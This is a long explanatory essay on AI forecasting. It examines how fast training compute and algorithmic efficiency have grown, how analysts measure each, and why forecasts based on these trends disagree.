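# Why forecasts of AI progress diverge from long-run trends in compute and algorithms

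## What drives AI progress, and how fast has computing power grown?

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, or how capable they will be by a given date. Forecasters have unusually good data on the inputs to AI progress. The computing power used to train the leading systems has grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for more than a decade, and training methods have become more efficient year after year. Many forecasts have nonetheless assumed a different pace. Some forecasters expected slower progress than what followed, some expected faster progress, and some have revised their estimates in one direction and then the other. It is puzzling that forecasts differ so much from these trends, and from each other, when all forecasters can see the same data.

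Some forecasters are insiders, who work at companies that train frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) and know unpublished results. Others are outsiders, who rely on public information. Superforecasters, people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments, are usually outsiders without a background in AI.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its errors on a large set of examples are small. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double when it grows at a constant percentage rate. For example, something that grows 5× a year doubles every 5.2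 months.

Compute interests forecasters because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. A common form is

L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

where L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and L₀ an error that no amount of scale removes. The constants a, b, p and q come from fitting the formula to many trained models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If the developer divides that budget well between a bigger model and more data, the removable part of the error falls as a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.15, for instance, ten times the compute would remove about 30% of it, and the next factor of ten would remove 30% of what was left. Steady gains therefore need exponential growth in compute. The formula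 also stops short of what most forecasts are about: it predicts how well a model guesses the next token, and somebody still has to work out what a model with that error can do.

### Effective compute

Compute is one of three inputs that OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", listed as driving the field. The other two, data and algorithmic innovation, are much harder to count. Forecasters usually fold them together as algorithmic progress: improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. The two kinds of growth then combine in an identity:

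effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the base year and training compute grows 5× a year, the same developer will use 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP two years later. If efficiency grows 3× a year, the new methods will need only one-ninth as much compute as the old ones for the same result. Effective compute, the amount the old methods would need to match the newer model, will then be 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP. That is growth of 15× a year, or 225× over two years. In orders of magnitude, compute contributes 0.70 a year and efficiency 0.48, so compute supplies about three-fifths of the growth.

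The 3× is the less certain of the two figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the most widely used records of AI inputs, has estimated algorithmic progress at 3× a year, with a range of 2× to 6×. Over two years, that range alone means the 225× could be anywhere from 100× to 900×. The identity also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and huge runs, which may not be true.

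### Extending a line or judging the obstacles

A forecaster can extrapolate from such a rate by assuming that compute and efficiency will keep growing as they have, then calculating the year in which effective compute reaches a given level. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is the best-known example. Another forecaster may start from the obstacles, asking what has to happen for the trend to continue (more chips, electricity, money and ideas) and how likely each seems. Someone who informally considers everything today's models still get wrong is also judging obstacles.

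Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that most people start out suspicious of extrapolating a straight line over many orders of magnitude. They make implicit guesses about the future instead, but after a while they notice that the line did better and come to prefer it. Becker offers this as an account of an intuition and says the post provides little direct evidence for it. The intuition could also come from selective memory, since people remember the lines that held. One of the field's most famous trend lines broke almost as soon as OpenAI published it.

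### The record of training compute

OpenAI's 2018 analysis estimated the training compute of well-known results in two ways. Where a paper described the model fully, the analysis counted operations. For AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, it multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 passes through the data, by 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, by two operations per step, and by three to cover the forward calculation and the correction that follows it. The result is a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Where a paper left out such details, the analysis multiplied the number of chips by their speed and by the days of training, and assumed that the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet, this method gives almost the same answer. The analysis aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a trend that spans many orders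 of magnitude.

OpenAI found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000× between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the faster growth would stop soon. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out that growth at that rate would quickly become unaffordable.

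Carey's argument held up. Three more years at the old rate would have meant more than ten doublings, but the LessWrong post *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted less than one in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021. Part of the trouble was that the old trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, which had used so much compute for its time that Epoch AI later left the AlphaGo systems out of its fits as outliers. Growth in compute did not end, however. The cost argument showed that 10× a year could not last, but it gave no rate to put in its place.

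A larger sample gave a calmer picture. Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 milestone systems and divided their history into a period before deep learning, a deep-learning era, and a large-scale era. They found compute "astonishingly regular" over time compared with the other things that bear on progress. Estimates since then have stayed within a fairly narrow band:

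| Models counted | Period | Growth in training compute | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known systems | 1959–2012 | about 1.4× a year | OpenAI |
| Largest well-known results | 2012–2017 | about 10× a year | OpenAI |
| Notable models | 2010–2022 | about 4× a year | Epoch AI |
| Notable models, later update | since 2010 | 4.4× a year | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest models at any date | since 2018 | 4.2× a year | Epoch AI |
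| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× a year | Epoch AI |

The last row gives the current figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. AlexNet took 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, while Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is a billionfold increase in about thirteen years, or about 5× a year.

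### Where the growth came from

A developer can raise training compute with faster chips, more chips, or longer training runs. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each since 2018 and found that chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips per run 1.69×, and the length of runs 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in compute, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

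Multiplying the three factors gives growth of 3.6× a year, a figure some accounts of AI progress use. Fitting a trend directly to training compute over the same period gives 4.2×. The estimates differ because of missing data. For some models Epoch AI knows the chip but not the length of the run, and for others the reverse, so each of the three trends is based on a different set of models. When its analysts kept only the models with all three numbers, the product grew 4.3× a year, in line with the direct estimate. The 3.6× figure is therefore probably too low. The 5× estimate is higher than 4.2× because it covers only language models and starts two years later.

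The same growth in compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in operations per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023, which together give 5.2×. (Longer training runs count as spending here, because developers pay for every extra month of chip time.) On these figures, about three-quarters of the growth in compute has come from bigger budgets. The spending figure is uncertain, however. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used a detailed cost model to estimate growth of 2.4× a year since 2016, with an interval from 2.0× to 3.1×. Epoch AI's newer estimate is above that range, so either spending growth has sped up or the two samples differ.

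Of the factors behind the trend, spending has the clearest limit. If spending grows 3.5× a year, a training run that costs $100 million would cost $4.3 billion after three years and $52 billion after five.

### The stock of chips and what it can serve

All of this computing happens on a world stock of specialised chips, which companies use both for training and for inference (running finished models to answer users). According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, that stock has grown 3.3× a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026) looks at new sales instead. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023,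 when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for hardware. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation. After a surge like that of 2023, the stock grows faster than new sales for a while, then settles towards their growth rate. This seems to have happened, as the stock's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, rose 2.6× between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

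Its capacity for inference rose 4.6× over the same twelve months, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, 2026). A count of FLOP per second misses most of this improvement, because memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed when a language model writes its answer. Arithmetic speed is the limit while the model reads the user's input, which it does in parallel. But it writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored context from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the parameters alone at 500 gigabytes for the open model Kimi K2.6.

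Epoch AI's new index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each carries a stored context of 262,000 tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones. That load is typical for AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports growth of 4.6× in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1×. Nvidia's Blackwell chips held half of the chip stock's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for this kind of work, since one GB300, the top Blackwell model, can serve eight times as much as the older H200. The index measures potential throughput, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the estimate. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next platform improves on the GB300 by only about 2.2×.

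Demand may be growing even faster. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about 10× a year, and one estimate puts growth across all providers at about the same rate. However, Epoch AI calls its comparison of supply and demand highly uncertain. A company that has to serve ten times as many tokens has fewer chips to spare for training.

### Why training compute has become harder to estimate

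Both of OpenAI's methods from 2018 depended on published details, and in most cases the analysts could also check their figures with the people who had trained the model. Leading companies have since stopped releasing such details. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training compute. Epoch AI could find figures for how fully developers had used their chips for only 22 of the models in its database.

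Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems or pieces of code, and software scores the attempts and strengthens whatever led to good ones. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, many of which the developer throws away. Estimating the total computing from the operations per training example therefore requires knowing how many attempts the model made. Estimating it from how long the chips ran also works badly, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and the old assumption that they are busy a third of the time has no firm basis.

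Even accurate figures for training compute can mislead forecasters. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. A forecaster who tracked only the size of the largest run would have recorded a decline. Much of a company's computing also goes into work other than the final run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes training to be about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, with the rest going to experiments. Models that reason at length before answering also use more compute after release, which training figures don't include.

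In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If training compute had kept growing 5× a year, a much larger run should have replaced it by then. Either nobody had trained a much larger model or nobody had disclosed enough for outsiders to tell, and public data don't show which. The 5× trend is therefore well supported up to about 2025 but less certain for the most recent year.

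### How long the growth can last

Longer training runs will probably stop contributing first. Epoch AI finds that frontier language models have trained for 1.4× longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months waste money. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and settles on chips and methods when the run begins. Starting earlier allows more computing time, T, but locks in older technology. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work done is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. With hardware improving 1.35× a year and algorithms 3×, g is about 1.4 per year and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, growth of 5× a year would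 fall to about 3.6×, unless developers add chips faster to make up for it. (The match with the 3.6× discussed earlier is a coincidence.)

Frontier companies have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, and by late 2026 spending on compute was rising 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. This cannot continue for long, because a group that starts with a quarter of the stock and grows 5× a year, while the stock grows 2.5×, would need all of it after two years. From then on, as Epoch AI notes, their growth would depend on how fast the world can produce chips, when investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

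The supply of compute responds slowly to large investments. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2025) estimated that renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time, while a $3 billion data center takes one to two years and a new $300 billion chip factory takes four to five. A company that waits to see what one generation of models earns before paying for the next can therefore expand quickly while it rents chips, but far more slowly once it needs new factories. Dylan Patel of the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, interviewed in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), expects ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, to be the main constraint by 2030, and does not expect electricity in the United States to be a problem. Funding is also getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of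 Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examined investment, data, hardware and energy separately and concluded that existing trends could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most likely causes of slower growth, and large-scale automation of research as a possible cause of faster growth. Data center construction partly supports this conclusion. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and companies have planned sites into 2028 that are several times larger than those of mid-2026.

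### What slower compute growth would do

The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on whether algorithmic progress would slow too. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which it does. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a stated probability, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. At 50% probability, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

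The model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency grows through experiments, which need compute of their own:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much more experiments yield, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the research budget, the growth of both parts of effective compute then depends on the growth of that budget. Since the time horizon and the budget have each grown at a constant rate, F must be a power law. The growth rates of the time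 horizon and compute, in orders of magnitude per year, are therefore proportional, so halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed most because more of the time leading up to them falls in the period of slower growth.

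Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their model is thin. It comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. Within each family, the time horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and the two slopes were similar. The line flattens somewhat at the top, and if the flattening is real, the delays would be longer. The proportionality itself follows from the model's assumptions. Several things grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, including OpenAI's staff, so it is impossible to tell from the smooth growth alone which of them drove progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That small difference assumes the research staff keeps growing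 at its usual pace.

AI systems that do research could make that assumption false. The model's structure rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. The model would also overestimate the delay if some algorithmic progress needs few experiments. Becker raises both points in *Straight lines on graphs*, and is now inclined to think that AI will pass remarkable milestones before any slowdown in compute affects progress.

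## How is algorithmic progress measured, and how fast has it been?

Analysts can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. If a certain test score took 10^22 FLOP in 2020 and 10^21 FLOP in 2022, methods became ten times as efficient in two years, or about 3.2× a year. The hard part is finding models from different years that perform equally well and whose developers disclosed enough to estimate their training compute.

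The best-known early measurement is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019, developers could do this with 44× less compute. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by 1.7× a year, and Cotra's 2020 forecast drew on this result. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated a shorter halving time of 9 months for image classification, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months that includes the older figure.

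### A scaling law that includes time

Language models are harder to compare across a decade, because the best ones of 2012 struggled to write a coherent sentence and would fail any test that is useful today. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI got around this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting one formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They judged each model by its log perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text. This is the error L in the scaling law given earlier. Their approach amounts to letting each parameter and each token of data count for more every year:

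L = L₀ + a/(N × e^(gt))^p + b/(D × e^(ht))^q

Here t is the number of years since a base year, g is the rate at which better methods make parameters more useful, and h is the corresponding rate for data. After t years, a model needs e^(gt) times fewer parameters (N) and e^(ht) times fewer tokens (D) to reach the same error. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given error falls at the rate g + h.

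Ho and colleagues found that this requirement had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The more precise figure of 8.4 months means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. Epoch AI based its estimate on this result, giving 3× a year with a range of 2× to 6×, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives. However, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to growth in compute, through larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms.

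The interval understates the uncertainty. Compute and methods improved in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate in the data, and when Ho and colleagues tried dozens of versions of the formula, they got a wide range of rates. A later update of the data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time and, like the identity for effective compute, that efficiency gains do not depend on scale. Ho and colleagues warned about the second assumption, which has turned out to matter a great deal.

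### Gains that grow with scale

At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, language models became about 22,000× more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind that gain. They began with ablation experiments, which replace one component of a working system with an older one and measure how much worse the system performs. They used a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They varied its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), its way of encoding word order, and several other components, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

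Most of these changes increased efficiency less than 2×, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects gives a modern transformer 21.7× the efficiency of an LSTM, the kind of network that language models used before, but a direct comparison found only 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues allowed for a further gain of less than 10× from inventions that they could not test well, such as mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Even with that allowance, the total gain was below 100× at small scale.

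They then compared whole systems at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy error threshold, and 29× as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77×. By contrast, the curve for a transformer without the post-2017 refinements ran parallel to that of the modern transformer, so the refinements saved about the same fraction of compute at every size in the experiment.

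The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues identify one more, the rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data. OpenAI's 2020 rule, known as Kaplan scaling, put too much of any budget increase into model size. DeepMind's 2022 correction, named after its model Chinchilla, increases model size and data equally. The two rules give similar results at the sizes OpenAI tested but diverge at larger ones.

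A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the removable part of the error falls as C^(−0.10) under an old method and as C^(−0.14) under a new one, where C is training compute, and that both methods do equally well at 10^17 FLOP. For every factor of ten that a new-method run adds above this point, an old-method run must add 1.4 factors of ten to keep up. The value of the new method then depends on the size of the run:

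| Compute of the new-method run | Compute the old method needs | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP | none |
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.5× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 16× |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 250× |

Suppose a developer adopts the new method once and then increases compute 5× a year. The developer's efficiency grows 1.9× a year relative to the old method, even if nobody invents anything else, but does not grow at all relative to the new one. If compute growth slowed to 2.2× a year, efficiency relative to the old method would grow 1.4× a year.

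Gundlach and colleagues think much of the measured progress in language models arose this way. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they account for a gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. The move to transformers contributes 352× and the Chinchilla rule 3.7×, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes about 2.6×, or 9% a year when spread over eleven years. An earlier version of the paper, which Tadepalli cites, gave a total of 6,930×, but its remainder was also about 2.6×.

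If this account is right, the two parts of effective compute are not independent. Slower growth in compute would immediately reduce measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same pace. The slowdown model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also ties algorithmic progress to compute, but it does so because researchers need compute for their experiments.

### Better data as a rival explanation

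In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that scale-dependence explains part of the result but doubts that it explains everything. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models trained with about 10^23 FLOP. This extrapolates over five orders of magnitude, and the way gains grow with scale could change over that range. The experiments also leave out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. And capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute hardly grew, which is difficult to explain if progress comes from using old inventions at larger scale.

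Ho's other candidate explanation is better data, following an argument by Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on barely edited text from the web. Now they filter it heavily, pay experts to write new material, and use existing models to generate more. They spend billions of dollars a year on this, which suggests that it improves their models considerably. Better data would also help explain the size of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that.

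Ho estimates algorithmic progress with a comparison that avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Ho compares this improvement with the effect of extra compute on other GPT models and gets 2× to 5× a year. For all training, including post-training, Ho's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This is higher than the older estimate of 3× partly because the 2024 study covered only pre-training, while early reasoning models alone brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

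In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) divides the same history by type of improvement. The core learning algorithm has become perhaps 10× more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Engineering for particular chips can make any one setup much more efficient, but the gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Better data and techniques that let models handle long texts also help, but Byrnes cannot give a general figure for how much. He puts reasoning and the ability to work with images in a separate category because they let models do new things, which an efficiency figure does not capture.

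As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600× less, seven years later. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6×, a better learning algorithm for 5×, engineering for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Of these, only the algorithm and the data would reduce the number of operations needed for training. Their combined reduction is 40×, or 1.7× a year, which happens to be the rate that Hernandez and Brown found for images. The total is reliable, but the split is a guess by Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model.

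Byrnes also questions a much-quoted 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes suspects that such figures include some gains that are also counted as growth in compute. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of time they do useful work drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might describe this as a 1.5× improvement in efficiency. But an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips, assuming normal utilization, has already counted that gain as compute. Amodei may have had a recent acceleration in mind, and he can see unpublished methods that Byrnes cannot.

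### Who trains the large models

Assuming that all developers have equally good methods also causes a problem. Parker Whitfill showed in a 2025 research note that estimates from historical data will be too high or too low if the quality of methods and the amount of compute are correlated within the same year.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds one point to a capability score, and better methods add half a point a year, equivalent to 3.2× more compute. Compute also grows 5× a year, which adds another 0.7 points, so scores rise by 1.2 points a year. An analyst who does not know how much compute raises the score has to estimate it by comparing large and small models from the same year.

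Suppose the true rate of algorithmic progress is 3.2× a year, and developers with ten times the compute also have better methods, worth 0.3 points. The analyst will see a difference of 1.3 points and credit all of it to compute. Growth in compute then seems to explain 0.91 of the yearly 1.2 points. The remaining 0.29 points, converted at 1.3 points per factor of ten, look like algorithmic progress of only 1.7× a year. If the large developers instead have worse methods, by the same 0.3 points, ten times the compute seems to be worth only 0.7 points and the analyst finds progress of 10× a year.

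Estimates of algorithmic progress come out too low when the best methods are used with the most compute, and too high when they are used with the least. In Whitfill's simulation, the error reached 4× in either direction. Applying some experimental results to the Epoch AI study, Whitfill found weak evidence that its estimate was nine times too high. Ho calls this potentially a "quite devastating rebuttal" and takes the factor of nine to apply to the growth rate, which would cut the estimate from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×.

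Developers of larger models could plausibly be more or less efficient than others. The richest companies can hire the best researchers, but a small developer has more reason to economize and can learn from models that others have paid for. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) has the best data on the question so far. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The paper regresses these scores on training compute, release period and developer, which removes the assumption that all companies are equally efficient. Developers of larger models seemed somewhat less efficient, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

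After accounting for differences between developers, Mertens and colleagues still found that shared methods improved by 7.5× between the first and last periods of their sample. The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5× a year. This is some reassurance that the older estimate of 3× a year did not just reflect which developers trained which models. The adjustment does not remove this bias completely, because efficiency also varies within companies. Among models from the main developers, the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency differed by 41×, after allowing for developer and date.

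### Catching up with the frontier and pushing it forward

These estimates mix two quantities that can grow at very different rates. Catch-up progress is how much the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls over time. Frontier progress is how much better methods contribute to the most capable models. Catch-up progress is easier to measure, since the analyst only has to wait for a model that reaches the same score with less compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well a model trained years ago would have performed with today's compute and the methods of the time.

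Catch-up can be faster because developers who are behind can learn from those ahead. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT while using 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting treats this as a gain of more than 30× because it ignores the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also doesn't help a developer build a model better than any that exists.

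Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50× among major developers, and almost 8,000× when smaller developers were included. Among the highest-scoring models, however, more compute explained 80–90% of performance, and better methods contributed only modestly. Their data probably exaggerate the role of compute at the frontier. The best early model in the comparison is Meta's Llama 2, although the much stronger GPT-4 was already available, and compute among the leading models in the sample grew by nearly 5,000×. At the usual 5× a year, it would have grown only about 50× over the same period. But the contrast between the frontier and the low threshold is large enough to remain after a considerable correction.

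The fastest widely discussed estimate covers only catch-up. In December 2025, Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher identified the models that had reached it with the least compute to date, then fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell about 60× a year on a weighted average across levels, and 16× a year at the median level. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

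A critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach a given level, the next model from a more capable developer will seem to show a huge advance. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the average dropped to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection.

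Other objections are that newer developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. The critic still agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress, and predicted roughly 13× over the following year on Scher's measure.

Fitting lines in this way can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Ho notes that a fivefold gain in one month compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, over a year. AI methods did not improve at that rate. The two models came from companies that used different methods, and the calculation treats the difference between them as change over time.

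Epoch AI's own estimate from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is 6× a year. The result ranges from 2× to 50× depending on which model family is used to estimate the effect of compute. The estimate excludes models that Epoch AI believes are distilled, so it is closer to a frontier estimate than Scher's.

### Evidence from prices

Companies publish the prices they charge for using a model but seldom disclose how much compute they used to train it. If better methods let a company provide the same quality with less compute, the price for that quality should fall. But prices reflect inference rather than training, and they depend on hardware costs, profit margins and competition.

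Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition keeps margins down because any company can host them. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs, about 1.3× a year, which left algorithmic progress of about 3× a year. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli quotes their figure as 3.22×, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8×.

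Tadepalli thinks the match with the 3× figure for training suggests that the two kinds of measurement agree. Byrnes considers it a coincidence and has the better argument. Companies keep distilling their newest large models into small ones, and a small model distilled from a good large model reaches scores that used to require a large model. This lowers the price of a given score even if nobody has found a more efficient way to train the large models, so the price data are mostly evidence of catch-up.

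Other price studies find much faster declines because they include the effects of hardware and competition. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. But a reasoning model may use many more tokens to answer the same question, so Luke Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated the lowest total cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen 47% a quarter, or 13× a year, since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe this as six times the pace at which computing became cheaper.

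Costs fall fastest for the newest capabilities. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report found that the cost of a record score falls about 66% a quarter at first (roughly 75× a year) and 32% a quarter after two years (roughly 5× a year). Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until others catch up. If so, part of the early decline reflects shrinking profit margins rather than technical progress. Benchmarks may also overstate the decline, because distilled models tend to do better on them than in other uses, as Epoch AI has pointed out.

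*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reaches a much lower figure with a method that statistical agencies use for computers. Its index relates the list prices of hundreds of models to their estimated capability each month and measures how prices change at constant capability, rather than tracking the cheapest model. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7. The whole decline came in 2025, when strong new models arrived at the prices of weaker ones. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty interval for those months is wide enough to allow a moderate fall.

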